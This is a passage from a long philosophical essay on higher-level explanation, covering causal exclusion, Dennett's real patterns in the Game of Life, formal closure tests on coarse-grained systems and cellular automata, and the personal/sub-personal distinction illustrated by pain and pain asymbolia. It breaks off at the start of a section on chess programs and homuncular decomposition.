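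List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it means that the cause guarantees the effect in a wide range of conditions, it includes cases that are not causation. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to become pregnant, but the pill is not the cause. Difference-making has a clear definition, and randomised trials measure it by comparing patients who took a drug with patients who did not. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, also holds that such dependence is sufficient for causation.

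The pill example shows that something can guarantee an effect without causing it. Kim could reply that by "production" he meant a physical process connecting the cause to the effect, not just a guarantee. But that would make production a poor guide to the causes that scientists look for. Doctors want to know what would happen if they changed the dose, and economists want to know what would happen if a government changed the coinage. They can answer these questions with higher-level generalisations whether or not Kim is right about production.

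### Better explanations or easier ones

Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, defends the view that some higher-level explanations are objectively better than any explanation from fundamental physics. On the opposite view, we might prefer to mention higher-level properties only because our minds are limited, even if those properties are causes. Suppose a singer shatters a glass by singing the word "shatter". An explanation that gives the pitch and loudness of the note is better than one that adds the meaning of the word, because the glass would have broken whatever the word meant, and that is true however much we can remember.

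Haug argues that this advantage doesn't require multiple realisation. Two sets of equations can describe the motion of a ball that moves in a straight line without spinning, one stating that its spin is zero and the other leaving out spin. Both apply to the same balls, but the shorter set better explains where the ball ends up. Haug says the same of Putnam's square peg. A reductionist could list every possible molecular structure of such a peg, and the list would cover the same pegs as a description of its shape. But the list would still mention chemical bonds and the angles between them, which are irrelevant to whether the peg fits the hole.

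It is harder to say how much an explanation should leave out. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's principles either fail to favour higher-level explanations or favour ones so abstract that they are almost empty. An example is the explanation that Sophie pecked because the triangle had a colour that makes her peck. It does perfectly on both questions, since she pecks at all such colours and no others, but it explains hardly anything.

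"She pecks at red" may also have a stronger lower-level rival than the claim about scarlet. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, adopts the standard that one generalisation explains more than another if it answers a wider range of questions about what would happen if things were different. A table listing every shade and whether Sophie pecks at it would answer every question that "she pecks at red" answers, as well as questions from people who know the exact shade but not whether it counts as red. Woodward's objection that the claim about scarlet leaves something out would not apply to this table.

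So proportionality gives us a reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet", but not to prefer it to the whole table. Haug could object, correctly, that the table is full of irrelevant distinctions between reds. But a reader with unlimited memory and patience would lose nothing by using it, and could see from it that those distinctions make no difference to Sophie. Their irrelevance is a fact about the pigeon, but whether omitting them makes an explanation better, or only shorter, depends on whether we count irrelevant detail as a fault in itself.

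## The Game of Life: patterns, prediction and a formal test of closure

With unlimited patience, we could predict everything that happens in the Game of Life from a single rule. The mathematician John Conway invented this game, which has no players, and Martin Gardner introduced it to a wide public in *Scientific American* in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and the whole grid changes in steps. What a cell does next depends on how many of its eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, are on now:

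- if exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is;
- if exactly three are on, the cell will be on;
- otherwise, the cell will be off.

People who study the game seldom work directly with this rule. They describe objects that travel, collide and destroy one another, although the rule is defined only in terms of cells. Since nobody disputes what the cells do, the game is a good place to ask what describing objects adds.

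### A glider in four steps

The smallest travelling object is the glider, which consists of five cells. In this diagram, O marks a cell that is on:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
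```

At step 0, the topmost cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have only one neighbour that is on, so they go off. The pattern's other three cells stay on. The empty cells just above the left end of the row and just below its middle each have exactly three neighbours on, so they come on. After three more steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right.

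Each cell is a fixed place on the grid, so no cell has moved. But if we treat the glider as a moving object, we can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 cells lower and 100 cells further right, unless it runs into something. To get the same answer from the rule, we would have to update the 25 or so cells in and around the glider 400 times, about 10,000 small calculations in all.

### Three stances

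In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses the game to explain three ways of predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we apply the basic rule to every cell. This is slow, but in the Game of Life it is never wrong.

From the design stance, we treat groups of cells as objects that work in a certain way. One such object, the eater, can destroy another, the glider, in four steps and then repair itself. Generalisations about gliders and eaters are *ceteris paribus* laws, because a few stray cells can break either object, so we can use them to predict quickly but at some risk of error.

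To take the intentional stance is to treat something as an agent that does what is sensible given its beliefs and goals. A pattern in the Game of Life can be complicated enough to treat this way. Enthusiasts have proved that gliders, eaters and similar parts can be combined into a universal Turing machine, a simple kind of computer that can run any program. William Poundstone estimated that a version able to copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen about three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

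Such a machine could play chess against itself. An observer who didn't know this would see only flickering dots. But someone who knew which streams of gliders stood for which moves could work out White's best move and use it to predict the next stream, without tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction would fail if the chess program played badly or if debris drifted into the machine and broke it.

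Dennett thinks we save just as much effort when we predict one another. We can be fairly sure that someone who sees a brick flying at them will duck. Nobody could work this out by tracing the light to the eye and the neurotransmitters from there to the muscles.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett wanted to know whether beliefs are real or only a convenient way of talking. He started with a simpler case, a picture with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A computer then changes some of the dots at random.

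One way to send someone this picture is to list all 900 dots in order, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Dennett calls this list the bit map. Another way is to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He based this criterion on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one with no description shorter than itself.

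Suppose the computer has changed nine of the dots. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so listing the exceptions takes 90 bits, and the whole description is far shorter than the bit map's 900. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them takes 2,250 bits, which is longer than the bit map, though a more efficient code could still describe the picture in about 730. If half are wrong, no code based on the bars is shorter than the bit map, and by Dennett's criterion the bars are no longer there, even though the same program made the picture.

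We often don't need an exact copy and can accept some errors in return for a simpler description. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones expects plain bars and allows for an error rate of, say, 10%. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but he has to do much more calculation for each bet. Brown may think that Jones's pattern is an illusion. Jones can answer that an illusion would have left him broke, but he is getting rich, perhaps faster than Brown because he can place more bets. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real and that which one to use depends on how much mistakes matter and how much effort the calculations take.

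Dennett extends this to theories about people. Jones and Brown might each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Brown's theory might correctly predict her suicide but get her choice between steak and lobster wrong, while Jones's theory does the reverse. If both theories do well over many years, and neither man can improve his own by studying the other's successes, Dennett holds that no deeper fact settles which theory describes her real beliefs. A scan of Ella's brain just before she acted would no doubt have favoured Brown. Dennett replies that using the scan means giving up the intentional stance, and that both men had accepted from the start that they would miss such details.

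The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that rival interpretations of a person were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, two ways to report the same facts. Dennett's example goes further, because its two interpretations lead to different predictions about the person, whereas switching temperature scales never changes a weather forecast. The example is invented, so it shows that two such theories are possible, but not that two have ever fitted a real person.

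### Neither realism nor instrumentalism

Critics complained that Dennett would not say whether he was a realist about beliefs or an instrumentalist, someone who regards a theory as a tool for prediction that need not be true. He had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that these are useful fictions, since the Earth doesn't really pull on a single point in the Moon, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett declined to choose because he thought his view was clearer than either label.

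Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if neuroscientists could find matching structures in the brain. Dennett thinks this demands too much, because the order in people's behaviour could be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which has that order itself. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something more accurate. Dennett agrees that a full enough description of the brain would predict more, but doubts that it would be worth the effort of using it. He also rejects Richard Rorty's suggestion that the pattern exists only for those who look for it. People can use a real pattern to make winning bets, but nobody has become rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see.

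So Dennett is a realist about whether a pattern exists and a pragmatist about which pattern to use, and these positions are compatible. But his criterion has other problems. John Haugeland pointed out that Dennett uses "pattern" both for an orderly arrangement, which can exist unnoticed, and for something an observer could recognise. The Game of Life raises a further problem. A record of 1,000 steps on a grid of 100 by 100 cells takes ten million bits if we list every cell. But the first grid and the rule determine the rest, so about 10,000 bits are enough, without any reference to gliders. A description in terms of gliders may also be shorter than the full list, which would make gliders real by Dennett's criterion. However, their main advantage over the rule is faster prediction, which the length of a description does not measure.

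James Ladyman and Don Ross revised the criterion in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. They require a real pattern to be projectible, and they exclude patterns when more economical ones carry the same information. They also consider how much computing a description requires, which deals with the problem about gliders.

Dennett also claims that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. He means patterns that we can test by changing something. For example, a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it, and changing its message will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. The boy Douglas's orders to the courthouse clock are not a counterexample, because they fail this test: the clock strikes whether or not he gives them.

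### Three kinds of closure

Dennett allows a higher-level description to lose some accuracy. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when such a description loses no accuracy. Their example is a computer program that adds two numbers. The result depends on the numbers but not on the state of any particular electron in the machine. They ask which natural systems have a higher level that is self-contained in the same way.

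The formal test of closure starts with a detailed process X and a coarse-graining of it, Z. In the simplest case, the state of Z at any moment depends only on the state of X at that moment. The test covers three kinds of closure.

Informational closure holds if the past of Z predicts the future of Z as well as the past of X does:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another.

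The test for causal closure groups histories in two ways. The first puts two histories of Z in the same group if they give the same probabilities for Z's future. The second groups the detailed histories of X, also by the probabilities they give for Z's future. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, because then every distinction in X that helps predict Z's future is already visible in Z.

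Computational closure compares Z's groups with a third set, in which the histories of X are grouped by what they imply about X's own future. Each set, together with the probabilities of moving between its groups, works like a simple machine whose states are the groups. Z is computationally closed if merging states of X's machine can produce Z's machine.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They also prove that, when Z depends only on the present state of X, both imply computational closure, but computational closure implies neither. The word "causal" can mislead, because the groups are based on probabilities. If X leaves out something important, as a record of only Douglas's orders and the clock would leave out the cogwheels, the test identifies what best predicts Z, not necessarily what causes it. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge this.

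### A system with four states

A coarse description can have one kind of closure without another, but the one in this small example has all three. A system has four states, a, b, c and d. The coarse description uses A for a or b, and B for c or d. At each step, a and b both have a probability of 0.3 of moving to B, and c and d both have a probability of 0.2 of moving to A. Anyone who knows that the system is in A can forecast a move to B with probability 0.3, and learning that it is in a would not change the forecast. This is also an exact case of conditional irrelevance, since every realiser of A gives the outcome the same probability.

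Now raise b's probability of moving to B to 0.5 and leave the rest alone. Suppose also that whenever the system enters A or stays there, it is equally likely to be in a or b next, and likewise for c and d in B. The forecasts from A are then:

| What the forecaster knows | Probability of moving to B | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the system is in A | 0.4 | 0.971 bits |
| That it is in a | 0.3 | 0.881 bits |
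| That it is in b | 0.5 | 1.000 bits |

Over 1,000 visits to A, the first forecaster expects 400 moves to B and is about right, but each forecast is off by ten percentage points. Someone who knows the exact state has an average uncertainty of 0.941 bits, 0.030 bits less than the first forecaster. Averaged over the whole run, including the time in B, the exact state provides 0.123 bits of information per step about the next coarse state, and the current coarse state provides 0.113. So the coarse description loses about 8% of the available information and is not informationally closed.

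It is still computationally closed. The machine for the detailed process has three states, one for a, one for b, and one for c and d together, since c and d have the same future. Merging a and b gives the coarse machine. But the figure of 0.4 depends on a and b being equally common. If someone made the system always land in b when it was in A, the probability of leaving A would rise to 0.5. The cancer rate in Sober's example changed in the same way when cigarette manufacturers switched carcinogens. No such change can happen in the original system, where the probability is 0.3 for both states.

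Computational closure can fail as well. Suppose the system never moves between a and b, so it stays in whichever one it entered until it leaves for B. The longer it stays in A, the more likely it is to be in a, which is harder to leave. The probability of moving to B therefore falls from 0.4 on arrival to about 0.38 after one further step in A and about 0.31 after ten. Because the best coarse forecast depends on the number of steps spent in A, the coarse machine needs a new state for every length of stay, and merging the three states of the detailed machine cannot produce all of these.

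Closure also occurs in more realistic systems. Rosas and colleagues discuss the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and, with a fixed probability, moves it to the other chamber. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the chosen one has a three in four chance of being among them, whichever 30 they are. The number on the left is therefore closed, and it tends towards 20. For trained networks, researchers use related tests that intervene on the activations. Rosas and colleagues' own test is difficult to apply to data from large systems, because the machines can have a huge number of states.

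### Searching 256 rules for coarse descriptions

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for closed descriptions in elementary cellular automata, which are simpler relatives of the Game of Life. Each automaton is a single row of cells that are either on or off, and a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some of them produce very complicated behaviour. Stephen Wolfram suggested that many such systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can predict them much faster than running them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* whether these systems might still be predictable at a coarser scale.

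Their method has four stages:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a way to replace each block with a single coarse cell.
3. Run the original rule for N steps and then coarse-grain the result.
4. Check whether some rule for the coarse cells gives the same result in one step, for every possible starting row.

This is a strict form of closure, because the coarse row has to determine its own future exactly. For blocks of four cells, there are 65,534 ways to assign each possible block an on or off value without giving every block the same value, and Israeli and Goldenfeld tried them all. They also ran a search that allowed more than two coarse states. It began by merging two kinds of block and merged more whenever the results conflicted.

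Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants that swap left with right or on with off. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that they only lacked the computing power to go further, and argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster search to reach blocks of seven. They found 56 new cases in which one elementary rule coarse-grains to another, all with blocks of five or six.

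One success is rule 184, a model of traffic in which each cell that is on represents a car. A car moves one place to the right if that place is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of cells and recorded only the number of cars in each pair. The three possible values, zero, one and two, follow an exact rule of their own and appear as empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

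Rule 146 is more surprising. It looks almost random, but if we take blocks of three and count a block as on only when all three cells are on, the coarse cells obey rule 128, in which a cell stays on only if it and both its neighbours are on. Changing one cell in the original row can cause differences that spread without limit but leave the coarse history exactly the same. In renormalisation, by contrast, the differences between magnets that physicists call irrelevant shrink away.

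Not all of the 240 rules became predictable. Some coarse-grain only to other rules that are just as complicated, and some coarse descriptions contain almost no information. Even for rule 128, the coarse description gives little information about most starting rows. If the original cells are on or off at random, one coarse cell in eight is on at the start, one in 512 after one coarse step and one in 32,768 after two. Rule 110 is an extreme case. It can carry out any computation, but it never produces the sequence off, on, off, on, off. If we call a block of five cells on when it has that sequence and off otherwise, every coarse cell is off from the first coarse step onwards. This description is closed and perfectly predictable, but we learn from it only that the sequence never reappears.

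### Closed descriptions with no interesting law

Pure noise is also informationally closed. Suppose that at every step someone tosses a fair coin beside the four-state system, and we count the result as part of the system's full state. Neither the earlier tosses nor anything else about the system helps predict the next toss. Both sides of the equation for informational closure are therefore zero, and the coin passes the test even though the only law it obeys is that heads and tails are equally likely.

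Rosas and colleagues address this by examining the machine for each closed description. Every history of the coin gives the same forecast, so its machine has only one state, and they class it as computationally trivial. They use the same standard to separate two cases that look alike. Under rule 150, with the ends of the row joined, whether the number of cells that are on is even or odd never changes. This is a genuine regularity, and its machine has two states because the system must preserve one bit of information about its starting row. Under rule 60, the number is even after the first step whatever the starting row, so there is nothing to preserve and the machine has one state.

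Compression rules out noise without any such addition, since a record of fair coin tosses has no shorter description. But it lets in descriptions that closure excludes:

| Higher-level description | Is it closed? | Can we compress the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a fair coin | Yes | No, it takes 1 bit per step |
| A and B, when a and b both move to B with probability 0.3 | Yes | Yes, to about 0.79 bits per step |
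| A and B, when b moves to B with probability 0.5 and a with 0.3 | No | Yes, to about 0.80 bits per step |
| A list of gliders that leaves out stray cells | No, a stray cell can destroy a glider | Yes |

The two versions of the four-state system compress almost equally well, although only one is closed. Compression depends on how much order the coarse record has, while closure depends on whether the detailed record would improve the forecast. An orderly description, such as Jones's bars, can still leave out details that would improve the forecast. A description can also leave out nothing useful because there is no order to find.

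A higher-level generalisation needs both order and closure to be informative and autonomous. Few descriptions of real systems are exactly closed, but we can measure how far they fall short. In the four-state system with unequal probabilities, the shortfall is about 0.01 bits per step. An observer could recover this information by checking for a or b each time. Dennett leaves that choice to the observer, and it depends on how much effort checking takes and how much a wrong forecast matters.

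## Pain: Dennett's personal and sub-personal explanations

Someone touches a hot stove and snatches their hand away. If we ask why, they say that it hurt. If we ask how they could tell, they have nothing to add. They could just tell, without inferring the pain from a symptom as a doctor infers an illness. Anyone who wants to know more has to turn from the person to the nerves and the brain.

In his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished two kinds of explanation of pain. He called explanations in terms of "people and their sensations and activities" personal, and explanations in terms of brains and nerves sub-personal. He thought that someone who moves from the person to the brain changes the subject, and that "in a very real sense we abandon the subject matter of pains". When he later wrote about the Game of Life, he instead treated the choice between a coarse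 description and a detailed one as a trade-off between error and effort.

### Why the nerves are a different subject

Molecular theory also explains what the gas law explains. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, takes Dennett to deny that anything like this could happen with people. On this reading, however good neuroscience becomes, it will not explain what we explain by saying that something hurt.

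Dennett's reason came from how we use the word "pain". In *The Mind and the Brain*, his 1965 Oxford thesis, he compared being in pain with being in thrall. We don't assume that someone in thrall has an object called a thrall, and we could say "I'm enpained" instead of "I'm in pain" without losing any meaning. If "pain" does not name an object, it names neither a brain state nor something non-physical, so Dennett could reject dualism without identifying pains with brain states. Fodor thought that money had no bridge law because too many physical kinds could be money, whereas for Dennett a bridge law for pain would have nothing at the personal level to connect to the brain.

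The thesis also sketches a mechanism in which incoming signals push an animal towards things or away from them with different strengths. A mouse that smells food will still retreat if the sight of a hawk pushes it harder. A person may decide that the taste of lobster is worth the bother of shelling it, but Dennett thought it simple-minded to search the brain for a lobster-eating pleasure signal that overrules a shelling-bother signal.

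One objection is that this leaves out the pain itself, since someone might feel compelled to pull away from the stove without being in pain. Dennett asked what would be missing. A man who hits his thumb with a hammer drops the hammer, sucks his thumb, dances about and curses, and he could not stop to bow if people applauded. Dennett saw no sense in adding that this man might still not be in pain. He thought the compulsion makes pain painful, and by compulsion he meant that the incoming signals normally outweigh all others.

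This is a sub-personal account of why pain compels us. Hornsby reads Dennett as thinking, by 1969, that no such account could succeed, because real pain does not compel us by natural law. Roth (2015), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, finds a milder view in Dennett's 1969 book. On Roth's reading, Dennett wanted scientists to be able to state, in their own language, when a sentence such as "she is in pain" is true, but he did not think such sentences were incomplete or that neural ones should replace them.

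### Explaining by reasons

The philosopher John McDowell gives a different reason for separating the two levels. He holds that when we explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, we show that they did roughly what they rationally ought to have done. Suppose a woman gets on a bus because she wants to go to Westminster and thinks the bus goes there. This explains her action because getting on is sensible, given what she wants and thinks. If she instead boarded a bus that she believed was going somewhere else, the mistake might be hers. Physical laws set no such standard for the things they describe, so when a planet leaves its predicted orbit, the mistake is the astronomers'.

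McDowell and Hornsby therefore use "autonomy" to mean a difference in kind between explanations. This is separate from conditional irrelevance, because even if the fine details of someone's brain affected everything they did, their reasons would still be subject to standards that do not apply to neurons.

Hornsby uses the distinction to reject the worry behind Kim's exclusion argument, that physical causes leave no role for the mind. She starts with Descartes's view that the soul moves the body by pushing on the pineal gland in the brain. When a woman raises her hand, her soul presumably wills the hand to rise, since it knows nothing about the gland. But a rational being can move one thing by means of another only if it knows how the second affects the first, so it is a mystery how the soul moves the hand. Hornsby thinks the mystery remains if we replace the soul with an event in the brain,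 because parts of the brain don't know how to move hands either. She concludes that only a whole person can move a hand because she wants to, and that the right answer to how she does it is that she just can.

The knowledge requirement is reasonable for someone who acts on purpose. But a falling domino can knock over the last one in a row without knowing anything, and most physicalists mean only this kind of causation when they say that a brain event moves a hand. Hornsby expects them to reply that they never thought bits of brain were agents. She answers that an agent is exactly what their account lacks. But Kim's argument requires causes only in the domino's sense, so the lack of an agent is not enough to answer it.

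Hornsby does leave neuroscientists a good question to answer, which is how our nervous systems make us able to feel pain. In McDowell's terms, they would be explaining what enables pain rather than what it consists in.

Pain is an awkward example for this reading. In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson (2014) objects that McDowell and like-minded philosophers limit personal explanation to reasons, whereas Dennett introduced it using a sensation as his example. We can ask whether, given the evidence, someone ought to believe that the stove is hot, but not whether they ought to be in pain. Hornsby can reply that pain gives people a reason to move their hands, but this explains what they do about the pain and not the pain itself.

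### Psychology below the person

Drayson reads the 1969 distinction as a defence of a new kind of psychology. In the 1960s, psychologists began to explain abilities such as seeing depth by dividing them into smaller tasks, like comparing inputs or evaluating information, and assigning each task to a part of the person. Critics objected that only people can compare and evaluate. They argued that a person's thoughts don't belong to the person's parts, just as water is wet but its atoms are not. Drayson credits Dennett with the reply that some parts behave enough like people for the same words to apply. On this reading, sub-personal explanations are still psychological, and they extend our ordinary way of explaining people to their parts.

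That describes Dennett's later view well, but probably not the view in his 1969 book. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, points out that in 1969 Dennett firmly rejected attributing beliefs or inferences to parts of the brain. He allowed only that events in the nervous system can have content, meaning that they can be about something. By 1978 he had accepted explanations that divide a person into simpler agents. Hornsby thinks Dennett abandoned his own distinction by doing so.

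A conference abstract of 2026, *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, offers a way to understand the disagreement, which is that Dennett had already treated different mental terms differently in 1969:

- Pain belongs only to the personal level, and an account of the nerves is about something else.
- A person's real reason for doing something corresponds to an event in the brain, which has that reason as its content and helps to cause the action.
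- "Aware" needs replacing. Dennett introduced two terms, one for what a person can report through the brain's language system and another that does not require such reports.

This seems a fair reading of the passages it quotes. It implies that we can't work out from Dennett's definition how the levels are related in all cases, because what he says about pain does not apply to reasons.

### Sorting statements first

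Careless use of the terms has led to bad arguments. Drayson gives an example from the philosopher José Bermúdez, who called Fodor's theory of the mind sub-personal because it explains thinking by computations on symbols in the head. Bermúdez added that sub-personal states are cut off from conscious reasoning, and concluded that Fodor could not explain how we evaluate our own thoughts. But the states that are cut off are those like the stored rules of grammar, which match none of the speaker's beliefs. Fodor's theory also includes symbols that do match beliefs, so the conclusion does not follow.

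Dänzer tries to prevent such mistakes by applying the distinction first to descriptive statements and then to explanations. A statement is personal if it is about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and sub-personal if it is about the person's parts or internal organisation. "My hand hurts" is personal, while "She is in a certain neural state" is sub-personal, even though its grammatical subject is a person. Whether an explanation is personal or sub-personal depends on the statements in it.

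This replaces an earlier proposal from *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (Drayson 2012). According to Dänzer, Drayson suggested that personal explanations cite earlier events while sub-personal ones cite components. Dänzer's counterexample is a man who can recognise flying mammals because he knows what bats look like and that no other mammals fly. That explanation is clearly personal, but the man's knowledge exists at the same time as the ability it explains. Some sub-personal theories also cite earlier events, such as those that explain how a listener understands a sentence by a series of processes in the listener's head, each leading to the next.

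On Dänzer's definition, "her hand hurts because nerve fibres in it are firing" joins a personal statement to a sub-personal one. The definition doesn't settle whether this is a good explanation. Autonomists and reductionists can both accept the definition, as intended, so it also doesn't settle whether the second half of the sentence is still about her pain.

### The interface problem

In 2005, Bermúdez gave that question its usual name, the interface problem. The problem is to say how our everyday explanations of people fit together with scientific explanations of brains and cognitive systems. Drayson (2024), in *Personal/subpersonal distinction*, describes three ways of looking for a scientific answer.

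One way to connect personal and sub-personal explanations is to divide an ability into simpler ones. Psychologists explain mental arithmetic, for example, by describing a store that rehearses sounds, another that handles images, and a controller that coordinates the two. A second way is to look for a match between thoughts and symbols, so that when a person reasons from two beliefs to a third, something inside them performs a corresponding operation on three symbols. This suits reasoning better than pain, because pain has no premises. A third way is to explain the person directly in terms of neurons, with no level of tasks or symbols in between. Pain would then be a complex pattern of neural activity. McDowell and Hornsby reject all three because they don't think laws or mechanisms can capture what it is to do something for a reason.

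The interface problem is about how personal and sub-personal explanations fit together, while the mind-body problem is about what minds are. Donald Davidson, for instance, thought that each mental event is also a physical event but that explanations by reasons are still autonomous. So we could know that a pain is an event in the brain without knowing how the two kinds of explanation relate.

Bermúdez also describes a co-evolutionary model, in which the two kinds of explanation develop together. The hot stove example gives this model some support. The first jerk of the hand is usually a spinal reflex, which can begin before the person feels anything. "Because it hurt" therefore explains why someone holds the hand under a cold tap, but often not why the hand left the stove. People sincerely give the wrong explanation, and we can correct it using facts about nerves. It would be hard to see how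 that could happen if the two kinds of explanation were about different things.

In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert thinks that there is no interface to explain, because there is no personal level. Philosophers have said that personal states are conscious, reportable and belong to whole people. Rupert accepts that some states are like this, and expects our best models of behaviour to include beliefs and conscious experiences alongside states that nobody can introspect, in whatever mixture predicts best. Solids and gases also have different causal properties, but we don't conclude that they belong to different levels of nature. He concludes that philosophers cannot learn about people's minds by reflection alone and leave the rest to science.

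### Pain that patients do not mind

Some patients who take morphine say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. Surgeons in the 1940s and 1950s heard much the same from people whose frontal lobes they had cut to relieve chronic pain. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a related condition, pain asymbolia, which often follows damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. These patients can say a pinprick hurts, but they do not pull away, and some smile.

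The evidence from asymbolia is limited because the condition is rare and doctors have to rely on what patients say. Some patients also fail to react to other threats, such as a raised fist, so they may have lost a general concern for their bodies and not only the unpleasantness of pain.

Still, the reports are a problem for the everyday generalisation that people in pain want it to stop. Two patients might both rate the strength of their pain at seven out of ten. One finds it very unpleasant and keeps pressing a button for more painkiller, while the other, who has had morphine, leaves the button alone. Their pain is equally strong, but the drug makes a further difference to what they do, so conditional irrelevance fails. Kim's example of a possible law for humans, that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety, would probably fail for the second patient too. He thought that psychology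 might have to divide by species, but that would not separate these two patients, since both are human.

The generalisation needs amending, but we can amend it in personal terms by saying that people want a pain to stop to the extent that it bothers them. Once we know how much it bothers each patient, it may make no further difference whether the relief came from a drug, an operation or an injury. This could turn out to be false, because morphine, for example, also makes people drowsy, and a drowsy patient may leave the button alone for that reason.

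The amended version fits McDowell and Hornsby's view quite well. The second patient has no reason to press the button, so it makes sense that she leaves it alone. Their view also allows everyday psychology to have exceptions, because they don't take it to be a set of causal laws. But we can also ask why the pain no longer bothers her, and a nurse will answer that she has had morphine. Hornsby could say that this only describes a change in what enables her to mind pain, but that is a strained reading of an ordinary answer to a question about a person.

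Drayson's reading explains the patients more directly. If one part of the brain registers where an injury is and how bad it is, and another makes us care, then damage could affect either part alone. Neurologists have reported the opposite of asymbolia in a stroke patient who found a stimulus to his hand clearly unpleasant but could not say what it felt like or exactly where it was. Together, the two conditions are better evidence for a division than asymbolia alone, though one such patient is limited evidence.

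Dennett's thesis deals with part of the problem. These patients report pain without the compulsion, which is the reverse of the imagined case he had to answer. If the compulsion is what makes pain painful, they have lost the painfulness and kept something else that they still call pain. Dennett allowed for such results when he wrote that some ordinary mental words combine several concepts that we can separate. Applying this to "pain" would mean treating the word as he treated "aware" in 1969, and giving up the claim that facts about nerves have no bearing on pain.

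*Critical Notice of Daniel C. Dennett Consciousness Explained* objects to a similar move in his later work, where he uses sub-personal facts to change what we accept as the facts of experience. The objection has less force here, because the patients drew the distinction themselves by saying they felt the pain but did not mind it. The patients' reports are more of a problem for Westfall, who in *Constructing Persons* counts a psychological state as personal if it corresponds to a kind in everyday psychology. Everyday psychology has a single kind, pain, which normally includes minding it, and it is unclear whether what these patients feel belongs to that kind.

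Rupert's mixed models resemble what happens in a hospital. A nurse who wants to know whether a patient will need more painkiller asks how bad the pain is and how much it bothers them, and also checks the dose and when they last had it. The nurse combines the patient's answers, which are personal, with the dose, which is not, in a single forecast. That is a good reason not to study the answers in isolation, but it does not show that they have no generalisations of their own. Whether they do depends on how often checking the dose would change the forecast once the patient has answered.

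## A chess program: breaking a player down into simpler parts

Nobody can yet list every process in the brain that contributes to pain and say what each one does. Programmers can do this for a traditional chess program because they wrote all of it, whereas many of the strongest programs now score positions with a trained neural network. People who play against a traditional program also describe it as a whole, for example by saying it wants to protect its king or hasn't noticed a threat. So we can compare true descriptions of the whole program with a complete account of its parts.

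### From a little man to a team of clerks

In 1968 Fodor imagined a little man who lives in the head and ties our shoes by following a book of instructions. Philosophers call such a figure a homunculus, Latin for "little man". The little man must already be able to read instructions and tie shoes, so his abilities need explaining too. If we explain them by a smaller man in his head, we need another man inside that one, and so on without end. Drayson describes how critics accused the psychologists of the 1960s of making this mistake by giving mental tasks to parts of people.

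In his book *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett answered by replacing the little man with a team whose members are each less clever than the whole. He took the method from AI programmers, who divide a task such as understanding questions in English among "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like", then divide each of those jobs among simpler agents. They stop at agents that only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, because a machine can do that. Dennett repeats the passage in *Competition in the brain* (2008) and still thinks it basically right.

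We can apply the method to chess by imagining an office of clerks who play by post. One clerk lists the legal moves, of which White has 20 at the start. This clerk has to know the rules but not which moves are good. A second clerk scores positions by counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then subtracting the opponent's total from the office's. A third clerk compares the scores and doesn't need to know they have anything to do with chess.

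To look ahead, the office lists each of its moves and each possible reply, and scores the positions that result. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that leaves the office with the lowest score. Suppose the two sides are level and the office is considering three moves:

| Move | Score after the opponent's best reply | Score if the opponent misses that reply |
|---|---|---|
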